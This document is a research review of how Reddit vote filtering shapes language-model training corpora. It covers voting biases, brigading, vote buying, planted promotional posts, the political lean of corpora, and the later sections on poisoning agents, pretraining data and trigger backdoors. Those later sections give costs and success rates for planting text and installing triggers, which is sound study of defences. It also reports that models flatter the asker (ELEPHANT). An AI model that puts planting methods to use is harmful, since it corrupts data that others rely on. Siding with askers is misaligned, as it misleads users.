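Reddit's etiquette guide tells users not to "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it", but *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021), which quotes the rule, notes that only some users follow it. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) likewise cites research finding that people rarely vote the way community guidelines ask them to. If everyone voted as the guide asks, a low score would mean that a comment was off-topic or broke a rule, and a vote threshold would hardly change the balance of opinion.

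### Agreeing with the majority

The subreddit `r/unpopularopinion` has its own voting rules, meant to reward opinions that really are unpopular. One user interviewed for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) complained that people instead upvote opinions they share and believe the rest of the world rejects. Moderators of `r/AskHistorians`, a forum for accurate answers about history, report that visitors mostly upvote attractive answers that fit their biases, while more accurate ones get fewer votes, according to research cited in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024). These are only impressions, though moderators see a great many votes.

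Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of twelve political subreddits about specific opinions, such as support for universal healthcare. People who agreed with an opinion said they would probably upvote it in 83.0% of cases when they thought most of the subreddit agreed too, and in 65.4% when they thought they were in the minority. After adjusting for factors such as how strongly people agreed, the gap was only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale and could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). The 439 responses came from only about 58 people, who were predicting how they would vote.

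The same people were much more reluctant to post minority opinions than to upvote them. They said they would probably post 27.9% of the opinions they thought were in the minority, compared with about half of those they thought were in the majority, and this difference remained after the adjustments. Suppose 70 members of a subreddit hold view A and 30 hold view B. If half of those who hold A and 27.9% of those who hold B post their opinion, B makes up 19% of the posts before anyone votes.

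Zhao and colleagues found such a gap in `r/politics`, where 74.4% of the links came from liberal-leaning sources but only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Self-silencing is one possible reason. Another is that, as Efstratiou notes, eight of the twelve most visited American news sites are rated left-leaning and only Fox is rated right-leaning. A moderate who links to whatever site has the story will therefore often add a "liberal" link.

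Comments that go against the majority rarely get negative scores. Pew Research Center (2016) found that 91% of Reddit comments had a positive score, 5% scored zero and 5% were negative. Since a comment starts at 1 point, one that everybody ignores counts as positive. When a minority opinion misses a threshold of 3, the reason is therefore more likely to be too few upvotes than many downvotes. Downvotes were rarest in subreddits devoted to a single presidential candidate, perhaps because few opponents posted there.

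Efstratiou studied members of four partisan subreddits who also took part in `r/changemyview`, where users invite others to argue against their opinions. The four were `r/The_Donald`, `r/Conservative`, `r/SandersForPresident` and the anti-capitalist `r/ChapoTrapHouse`. Efstratiou matched each participant with a member of the same subreddit who had a similar history of political commenting but had never used `r/changemyview`.

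On average, participants' comments in their home subreddits scored lower than non-participants' comments, by 2.5% in `r/Conservative` and up to 19.2% in `r/SandersForPresident`. Much of this difference came from a few very popular comments, which non-participants were more likely to have written. With geometric means, which give these comments less weight, the differences were between 1.8% and 7.2%. In `r/Conservative`, the difference was not significant in two of the four analyses.

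These penalties are small, and they apply to people rather than opinions. The participants may have scored lower because they disagreed with their subreddit more often, but their comments were also harder to read, less hostile and less confident. Isolating the effect of disagreement would require comparing comments that take opposite sides but are written in the same style.

### Votes for the headline

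A vote on a link may have little to do with the opinions in the linked page. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that, in 73% of cases, they voted on a post without first opening its content.

These voters had seen only the title, which the person submitting the link can word as they please. Someone could post a dry budget report under the title "Senator's tax cut was a disaster, new figures show" and collect upvotes from people who dislike the senator. OpenAI's filter would then have put the report into WebText without the title that won the votes. The selected pages are therefore probably less slanted than their titles were. Sites that write headlines to suit a subreddit's politics would still have an advantage, because many people copy the headline as their title.

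### Tone

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) is the largest study of wording and votes. It used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, written between May and September 2020, and compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit's scores with posts from the bottom half on the same day. It adjusted for the time of posting and for each author's account age, activity and earlier scores, so that popular authors' habits wouldn't be mistaken for the cause of their popularity.

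The results in the table are odds ratios. The odds of a high score are the probability that a post gets one divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1.4 means the odds are 40% higher. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, a typical amount of variation between posts. The last column applies the ratio to a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a high score.

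| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion rather than asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Easier to read | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| More adverbs, such as "very" and "really" | 1.05 | 25.9% |
| More words for positive emotions | 1.04 | 25.7% |
| More words for sadness or for anxiety | 1.01 each | 25.2% |
| More hedging, such as "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.97 | 24.4% |
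| More toxic | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| More conjunctions | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| More of its sentences are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

The form of a post mattered far more than its emotional tone. Neither politeness nor the overall balance of positive and negative words had a significant effect. No topic did better than others across all the subreddits.

Goyal and colleagues describe these effects as causal, which is right only if they adjusted for everything that affects both the wording and the votes. They couldn't adjust for attached pictures, for example. If people write short, simple text to go with a photo, and the photo wins the votes, simple text will look more persuasive than it is. The label for the first feature is the researchers' interpretation. A program found a direction in which posts varied, and they chose the label after reading the 60 most extreme posts with help from GPT-5.

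The comparison in the table is also more relevant to methods that rank texts against each other, such as DataComp-LM's choice of top answers or the paired comments that Askell and colleagues used at Anthropic, than to filters with a fixed threshold. A post in the bottom half of a busy subreddit can easily have 20 points, enough to pass a threshold of 3.

*Humour and length.* None of these features measures humour well, because word counts can't be used to tell whether a post is funny. The "just funny" links that WebText's developers expected therefore remain a guess. The evidence on length is mixed. High-scoring stories on `r/WritingPrompts` were longer than the others, but in the partisan subreddits the less popular `r/changemyview` participants wrote a larger share of long comments than the users they were matched with.

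### Does a vote threshold make a corpus calmer?

*Dolma* drops comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly on the grounds that they are more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. The study it cites for this examined comments from October 2018 in Reddit's three most popular subreddits. For 14.5% of users, the votes on their comments predicted the emotions in what they wrote afterwards, with positive emotions following upvotes and negative ones following downvotes.

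That doesn't show that low-scoring comments are themselves more emotional. If a downvote makes someone angry, the anger appears in their later comments. Removing the downvoted comment leaves those later comments in the corpus unless they also score badly.

The study also found that downvoted comments attracted more engagement than upvoted ones, which comes closer to *Dolma*'s claim. But in Dolma, each reply is a separate document and is included based on its own score. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) reports the opposite for posts, which had more comments when their share of upvotes was higher. This isn't surprising, because Reddit shows such posts to more people.

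If only about a tenth of comments score zero or less, as in Pew's data, most of the comments the threshold removes probably have 1 or 2 points and got few votes. We can't infer much about these comments from findings about downvoted ones.

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, which compares comments' scores with their toxicity in political subreddits. The correlation was 0.028, so toxicity accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores. Goyal and colleagues did find a small penalty for toxicity. If the effect keeps compounding, even a post five standard deviations more toxic than average would have a 20.5% chance of a high score instead of 25%. They also found that posts with more emotional words did slightly better.

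The vote threshold probably does little to make the corpus calmer. *Dolma* also dropped comments that moderators had removed, which may well have excluded more hostility than the threshold did. Rajadesingan and colleagues calculated their correlation without removed comments, so the worst comments may already have been missing from their data.

### Moral framing

The best-known evidence that moral language spreads comes from Twitter. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Tweets with these words spread further among people with similar politics than between people with opposing politics.

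Moral outrage may not attract upvotes the way it attracts retweets. A retweet shares a message with the user's followers under the user's name, so people may share moral outrage partly to show where they stand. An upvote is anonymous, and Reddit users can downvote a moral lecture they dislike, whereas Twitter had no downvote button. Goyal and colleagues can't tell us whether moral language wins upvotes, because the word lists they used have no category for it.

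On the Reddit forum `r/AmITheAsshole`, people vote directly on moral judgements. Users describe something they did in a conflict, such as refusing to lend a sister money for her wedding, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with an abbreviation, including YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole") and ESH ("everyone sucks here"), and give reasons. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment.

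The winning verdict may not be the one most readers support. Suppose 60 readers think the author did nothing wrong, 40 think the author did, and each upvotes one comment. The 60 split their votes equally among six NTA comments, which get 10 each, and the 40 split theirs equally between two YTA comments, which get 20 each. The bot then announces that the author was in the wrong. Readers can actually upvote as many comments as they like, which reduces the problem, but an early or well-written comment can still decide the verdict.

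In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) took 200 recent requests from other advice subreddits, on matters such as relationships and the law. They showed paid raters the two highest-scoring replies to each request without saying which had scored higher. The raters found the second-highest-scoring reply more helpful 41% of the time. Random choices would have given 50%, so the order of the top two carries some information about helpfulness, but not much.

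In *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit* (2022), Botzer, Gu and Weninger found that posts tended to get higher vote scores when readers judged the poster favourably. A filter that keeps high-scoring posts would therefore favour stories told by people whom readers consider innocent. This might teach a model that the person telling a story is usually in the right, though nobody seems to have tested that by training models with and without the filter.

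A comment threshold like *Dolma*'s keeps every long enough verdict that reaches 3 points, so a thread can supply arguments for both sides. *Dolma* stores each comment separately, without the story it judges. A model trained on this text would learn how people argue about blame, but often without the facts needed to tell whether they were right.

Much of this moral style comes from the forum's format rather than from voting. Every comment, whatever its score, answers the question of who was at fault. An adviser who would rather discuss how to repair the relationship has to do so as part of a verdict. Votes may also favour firm verdicts over hesitant ones, as the small penalty for hedging in other subreddits suggests.

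Assistants often side with whoever is asking instead of repeating the forum's judgements. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave 11 language models both sides of conflicts from the subreddit, each told as if by the person asking. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. A model that had only learned the winning verdicts would have sided with the same person both times. The tendency to side with the asker may come from post-training, which rewards responses people like, so an assistant's answers are a poor guide to what its base model learned from Reddit.

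### How votes change what people write

Besides sorting existing text, votes may influence what people write. If people write more of what they see upvoted, votes affect the text a developer collects even if the developer ignores the scores.

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) is a quasi-experimental study that compares similar people who did and didn't receive positive feedback. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, people whose posts were highly upvoted or won awards went on to write posts that got more positive feedback than they would have otherwise, and moderators removed fewer of their posts. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which social media users who suddenly went viral posted more often and made their posts more like the one that had succeeded.

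The evidence on how downvotes affect people's later writing is mixed. PsyPost's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* describes research in which people whose intensely worded comment received a score below zero used milder language the next time they mentioned the same topic. But in the study that *Dolma* cites, downvotes were followed by more negative emotions. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite an analysis of several platforms in which people wrote worse after receiving more downvotes. These findings could all be true if, for example, people become milder about the topic that was downvoted but ruder about others. The studies also measure different things, since a comment can be negative without being intense.

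Upvotes can also reward bad behaviour. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that people who got upvotes for uncivil comments went on to write more toxic ones.

Much of the adaptation seems to happen before a person has received any votes. Rajadesingan and colleagues studied newcomers to 65 political subreddits whose toxicity was stable and unusually high or low. In `r/NeutralPolitics`, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits, and newcomers' first comments were 13.2 percentage points less toxic than their earlier comments elsewhere. In `r/uncensorednews`, which was unusually toxic, newcomers' first comments were 10.4 points more toxic than their earlier ones.

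Across the 65 subreddits, adjustments newcomers made before their first comment accounted for about 59% of the gap between the local norm and the average, and differences in who chose to join accounted for another 28%. Newcomers hardly changed during the rest of their first month, when their own comments were getting votes, and their behavior in other subreddits stayed the same. Votes could still have played a part, because newcomers can see which comments score well before they write anything. But they can also read the rules and copy the general tone, and the data can't separate these influences.

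Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues studied how changing the voting buttons affects political discussion. They collected 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Moderators in nine of these subreddits had hidden the downvote button or removed voting. The researchers used a language model to label the kinds of argument in each comment, then compared the nine subreddits before and after the change with others that had kept both buttons.

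After moderators hid downvotes, demagogic rhetoric (emotional appeals, unsupported claims and talk of "us" against "them") became less common. In `r/politics`, the share of comments with unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9%, and the share with factual or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. The trend reversed when some subreddits then removed upvotes too. In `r/Conservative`, demagogic arguments rose from 13% to 16%.

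If the buttons caused these changes, upvotes encourage better arguments and downvotes discourage them. The researchers call their results mainly observational, since moderators decided when to change the buttons and may have changed other things at the same time. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because unsupported arguments with both buttons start at 11% in one comparison and 5.8% in another.

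Comparing a corpus before and after vote filtering shows what the filter selected, but not how writers had already adapted to votes. If a subreddit's members stopped expressing a view years ago because it never won votes, that view will be missing from both versions, and the filter will look harmless. Comparing Reddit with text from a site without votes could help, but the two sites would differ in many other ways.

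### What holds from one community to the next

The best-supported finding about tone is that plain, confident writing tends to score higher. Across 100 subreddits, simpler posts scored higher and hedged ones slightly lower. In the four partisan subreddits, the less popular group wrote in a more complex and less confident way. The two studies used different methods and covered different years and mostly different communities, so their agreement is reassuring. Words like "perhaps" may therefore be less common in a corpus of top-scoring text than on Reddit as a whole, though an odds ratio of 0.97 suggests that the difference would be hard to notice.

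Votes also seem to favour the local majority, so an opinion that wins in one subreddit can lose in another.

Hostility shows the clearest reversal. It lowered scores slightly across the 100 subreddits, but Efstratiou cites a study of `r/The_Donald` in which the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained much more extreme and hateful speech than less popular ones. In the partisan subreddits, the more popular group was also the more hostile one. An average over many subreddits can hide these differences. The near-zero correlation in political subreddits, for example, could arise because some communities reward hostility and others punish it.

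Some communities may also prefer a moderate amount of a behaviour to a little or a lot of it. *ValueScope* (2024) describes a way to estimate how much a community approves of each degree of a behaviour, and to find the point where approval is highest. A forum might, for instance, like fairly sarcastic comments but dislike both earnest and very sarcastic ones. Odds ratios like those in the table would not show such a preference, because they are calculated on the assumption that more of a feature always helps or always hurts.

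The strongest quantitative evidence on moral-emotional language still comes from Twitter. Repeating the Twitter analysis on Reddit would be fairly easy, since archives contain comments and their scores. Comparing comments within the same thread, separately for each subreddit, would show whether moral outrage wins votes everywhere or only among people who already agree.

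## Brigading, bought votes and planted text

Some votes don't reflect any reader's taste, because someone organised them or paid for them. In brigading, a group arrives together, usually from outside a community, to push votes up or down. Vote buyers pay strangers for their votes. A sock puppet is an account whose owner pretends to be someone else, often several people at once. Sellers also plant promotional text, written to look like an ordinary user's opinion. Brigades and bought votes change the scores, planted text changes what people vote on, and sock puppets can do both.

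### Brigades between communities

Reddit doesn't publish who voted, so researchers who study conflict between subreddits count comments instead. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) found 137,113 links from a post in one subreddit to a post in another, among 36,000 subreddits between January 2014 and April 2017.

For each link, the researchers compared how many members of the linking subreddit commented on the linked post in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared. They counted a mobilisation when this number rose by more than a factor of 1.6, the increase on similar posts without a link. Of the 22,075 links that met this threshold, a classifier labelled 1,809 as having started with a hostile post. One such post invited readers of `r/conspiracy` to look at the "brainwashed idiots" in `r/Documentaries`.

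Fewer than 1% of the subreddits that posted links started 74% of the hostile mobilisations. There were about 45 mobilisations a month across the whole site. Even if each had changed a hundred scores, they would have changed 181,000 in total, compared with the 45 million links that passed WebText's threshold. But the method misses raids organised without a link, for instance in a private chat, and the classifier was right only about 80% of the time. After a raid, the defenders commented less in their own subreddit and the attackers commented there more, so a raid may also change who votes there long after it ends.

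Researchers disagree about how easy brigades are to catch. Glenski and Weninger thought ordinary spam detection could stop most of them, while *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) calls them hard to detect. The difficulty may depend on which accounts take part, since a hundred new accounts that all vote within a minute are conspicuous, but long-standing members of a rival subreddit look much like ordinary visitors.

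### Bought votes and false accounts

*A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes 68 vote-buying campaigns on a website where people do small tasks for money. The buyers paid for 32,832 votes in total, many of them in contests such as one for the best female vocalist. A contestant trying to win a holiday bought 1,703 votes at $0.12 each, or about $204. The prices in these campaigns are only a rough guide to what votes cost on Reddit.

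The best figure for Reddit comes from its chief executive, Steve Huffman, who said in June 2026 that the company cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Nobody outside Reddit knows how many it misses. Reddit had 2.2 billion new posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to ailewu's *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post from Reddit's policy team. Reddit therefore cancels roughly one vote for every six new posts or comments.

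The easiest and most common kind of vote manipulation, according to Glenski and Weninger, is "vote nudging", in which one person adds a few votes to their own post or downvotes its competitors. Their experiments imitated it with random votes.

Reddit also announced in April 2026 that it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day. Some fake accounts advertise products. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described bot-run accounts that replied to people all over the site, and a startup that promised to turn Reddit into "a steady stream of customers". Other fake accounts have argued about politics or morals. The University of Zurich confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that one of its research projects had used chatbots in subreddits to study whether AI could reduce polarisation.

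### What it costs to get into a corpus

A post starts at 1 point, so a manipulator needed two votes to get a page to WebText's threshold of 3, which would cost 24 cents at 12 cents a vote. To supply 0.1% of WebText's documents, someone would have needed about 8,000 pages and 16,000 votes, assuming every page survived the later cleaning. OpenWebText2 combined the scores of posts that shared a link, so a manipulator could post the same link three times instead of buying votes.

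Honest voters offer limited protection. They may well downvote an obvious advertisement in a busy subreddit, but the same vote threshold applied in subreddits with hardly any readers to downvote it.

Planting the top answer in a large community takes far more votes than getting a page into WebText, which took about two. If the best answer in an ELI5 thread has 2,000 points, a planted answer needs about a thousand times as many votes. Herding could supply some of them, but thousands of suspicious votes are easier to notice than two. The planted answer would also have less effect, because DataComp-LM used about 100,000 popular answers to train a classifier, and one more would barely change which web pages the classifier selects.

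Manipulators can also remove text. A single downvote removes a comment with 3 points from Dolma, while removing one with 400 points would take 398. Opinions that get few votes are therefore the easiest to remove.

### Reddit's defences and the delay before collection

According to Stoddard, Reddit used to hide its real vote totals by changing the displayed upvotes and downvotes by the same amount, which left the score accurate. This presumably made it harder for manipulators to check whether their votes had counted. According to Reddit's *Transparency Report 2021*, 91.8% of removals by its employees that year were for "content manipulation", which includes spam, brigading and vote manipulation. Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem* reports that by 2026 Reddit was using language models to catch around 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day.

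Developers often collect a corpus months or years after people voted, which gives Reddit time to cancel false votes and moderators time to remove posts. But the delay helps only if the developer uses scores recorded after this cleanup. An archive that copied a score an hour after posting would preserve bought votes that Reddit cancelled the next day. The delay can also be too short. Reddit quarantined `r/The_Donald` in 2019, more than a year after the last links in WebText.

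### The r/biohackers case

In late May 2026, the moderators of `r/biohackers`, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, though members can still discuss them in weekly threads. The subreddit had roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* first reported the moderators' explanation that companies selling these products were filling the subreddit with promotional posts so that chatbots would repeat them. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation.

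A moderator gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone who appeared to be an ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After a series of comments, the author edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

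Edits like this are a problem for vote filtering because a post keeps its score when its text changes. People may upvote a request for help that later becomes an advertisement, and a developer may then collect the advertisement with the request's score.

Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) adds that the suspicious accounts had posting histories and looked human, so moderators increasingly had to recognise patterns themselves. Reddit told Mashable that it uses human reviewers and automated tools to remove such content. The reports are good evidence that moderators faced a lot of suspected promotion, but they don't measure how much of it was planted or whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

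### Text an assistant looks up and text it learned from

The companies in the `r/biohackers` case seem mainly to have wanted chatbots to find their posts when answering questions. An assistant with web search can read a Reddit thread while it prepares an answer. The thread influences that answer but doesn't change the model, and the influence should end once the thread disappears from search results. Training on a post does change the model, and deleting the original doesn't undo that, although the post is only one among millions or billions of documents.

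Most of the recent evidence is about search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write reports. Without posting anything online, they altered pages as the systems retrieved them, and found that a short planted passage could get an invented product into a report. On questions adapted from supplement subreddits, altering one page led the systems to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

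This is weak evidence about a base model's values. A planted sentence can work in search without any votes, but Dolma's length rule would exclude it. Text that a company plants for search today may still enter a training corpus later. Reddit licenses its text for training, so a developer could receive the same promotional posts that moderators are trying to remove.

### Planted comments in pretraining

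In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites could get into training data. They replaced comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text and ran the copies through the filters published with Olmo 3.

They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Simple rules then passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters let through 5.5%. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the corpus is therefore

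$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. But planted comments would reach 0.13% of documents only if someone tried to post on every page in the crawl. The estimate may also be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Other developers' filters could give a different result.

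Olmo 3's classifier, whose examples of good text included upvoted ELI5 answers, offered little protection against planted text. It scores whole pages, so a planted comment can pass the filter because of the article above it. Rewriting the corpus with a language model removed almost all planted gibberish, but planted opinions survived in 65.3% of the pages that contained them.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained small amounts of planted text. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. To test a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to two statements that were identical except that the names were swapped. A model without planted text preferred the promoted company 51% to 57% of the time. The planted text raised this by the following numbers of percentage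 points:

| Model size | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

With 0.1% planted text, the base models shifted by about 19 points regardless of size. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant examples then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. When the planted text had no labels marking it as dialogue, the largest model's shift fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero.

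The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted tokens. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% and the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% each trained on between 250,000 and 300,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by similar amounts, 11.1 and 9.5 points.

These experiments tested preferences between companies. Each used only 40 different planted texts, so at the 0.1% rate the largest model must have seen each text tens of thousands of times. Deduplication would probably remove many such copies from a real corpus. Planted text about abortion or immigration would also have much more competition, because millions of web pages discuss those subjects, while few compare Citroën with Renault. The experiments show that a small amount of one-sided text can change a narrow preference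 in a base model, but not that the same amount would change its politics.

### Why a trigger is different from a change of values

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data in which a particular phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 of these documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

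This is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, so it doesn't show that 250 Reddit posts could make a model conservative or vegetarian. The trigger phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so nothing in the rest of the corpus contradicts the planted documents. The model can learn the rule without changing how it continues any other text, and the attackers want it to behave normally otherwise. A value prior applies to ordinary prompts, where planted opinions compete with everything else people have written on the subject.

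Narrow preferences may lie somewhere in between. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on roughly 520,000 planted tokens at the lowest rate, and its preference shifted by 11 points. Changing a model's preference in an obscure product comparison might therefore take about as much planted text as installing a trigger, though the two teams used different models and measured different things.

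Backdoors can also weaken. Another trigger, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually became less reliable when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

### Requiring agreement across groups

One way to make votes harder to manipulate is to count agreement between people who usually disagree. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

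$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political left and right. The remaining number, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints can't explain. The system estimates all of these from past ratings, and a note normally needs an $i_n$ above 0.4 to appear publicly.

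Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and all users are equally generous ($i_u = 0$). Ninety users with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate a note as helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it as not helpful. If we ignore a penalty that keeps the estimates small, $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 1$ fit these ratings exactly, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, although 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes would give it a net score of 80 on Reddit. If all 100 users had rated it as helpful, $i_n$ would be 0.8 and the note would appear.

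A brigade from one side therefore can't win by numbers alone, but the system has other weaknesses. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. Over 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even when every rater was honest. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the others were, could suppress nearly all of one side's helpful notes while leaving the other side's almost untouched.

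Manipulators can also fake agreement. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts whose earlier ratings made them look like political opponents, then had them all support the same note. If the fake accounts could take any viewpoint found among real users, fewer than ten extra ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Within the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%.

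Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, put the cost at about $30 per note. That's over a hundred times the 24 cents that two votes cost on the black market, but still cheap for a company or a political campaign. Their estimate leaves out X's other safeguards. X has since added another safeguard, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from users and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much.

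Developers couldn't apply this method to Reddit's existing scores, because it requires knowing how each person voted on many items, and only Reddit has that information. As a rough substitute, they could keep links that scored well in subreddits with opposing politics. That would make it harder for one community alone to get a page into the training data, but it would also favour uncontroversial pages. A page could still pass because one subreddit agreed with it and the other enjoyed making fun of it.

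## Whether the model takes on the values of the filtered corpus

Training on more left-wing text may not make a model more left-wing. A base model learns to continue both left-wing and right-wing text, so changing the mix might mainly affect how well it imitates each side. Post-training could then hide any remaining lean. Some researchers have compared existing corpora with the models trained on them, and others have deliberately changed the training text and measured the result.

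### Corpora with and without vote filtering

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured the politics of several open corpora. They drew random samples by reservoir sampling, which works on collections too large to load at once. The program keeps the first $N$ documents, then adds each later document, number $k$, with probability $N/k$, replacing a randomly chosen document already in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's model before Olmo 3, the sample from the main pretraining data had 299,915 documents.

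For the revised study, two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were prompted to consider partisan wording (such as "death tax" rather than "estate tax"), political positions and what the text left out. If only one model found a lean, the document got that model's label. If they found opposite leans, it got Gemma's.

Ceron and colleagues tested each model on 2,923 human-labelled news articles. Qwen correctly classified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma 68% and 50%. The models labelled most of the others neutral, so the study probably undercounts left-leaning text. At Qwen's rates, a corpus with 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one would appear to have about 1.7. The error matters less for comparisons between corpora, since it affects all of them.

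Qwen also gave a political label to about 10% of the neutral articles. That could be a problem, because on average only 5.4% of the pretraining documents got a political label. Most web pages are probably easier to recognise as neutral than news articles, but a 1% error rate on neutral pages would still account for about a sixth of the documents with a political label.

The pretraining corpora all leaned left:

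| Corpus | Role of votes | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Vote thresholds, and a classifier trained on upvoted links | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | None | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (for Olmo 3) | A classifier trained partly on Reddit answers | 1.77 |

RefinedWeb is a useful comparison because votes played no part in its filtering. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) explain in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that they used machine learning only to identify a page's language, because they worried that a learned quality filter would add biases. Simple rules removed spam and repetition, and a blocklist removed pornographic and fraudulent sites. The team also blocked reddit.com, Wikipedia and other sources that developers often add separately. The filters still involved some value judgements, since the blocklist had a small category for hate and racism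 with 390 entries.

So a corpus without vote filtering also leans left, and by more than Dolma 3 does. Votes can't be the only cause of the lean in these corpora and may not be a cause at all. Some of the lean probably comes from who publishes a lot of text online. Among the biggest sources in OLMo 2's pretraining data, news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones.

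Vote-derived classifiers do not necessarily push a corpus to the right. If Dolma 3 were RefinedWeb with one more filter, that filter would have to pass right-leaning documents 1.28 times as often as left-leaning ones (2.27 divided by 1.77). But the data for OLMo 2 suggest the opposite. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the model's main pretraining mix came from DCLM-Baseline, the web text that the DataComp-LM classifier selected. If that classifier favoured right-leaning pages, OLMo 2's data should lean less to the left than RefinedWeb, but they do not.

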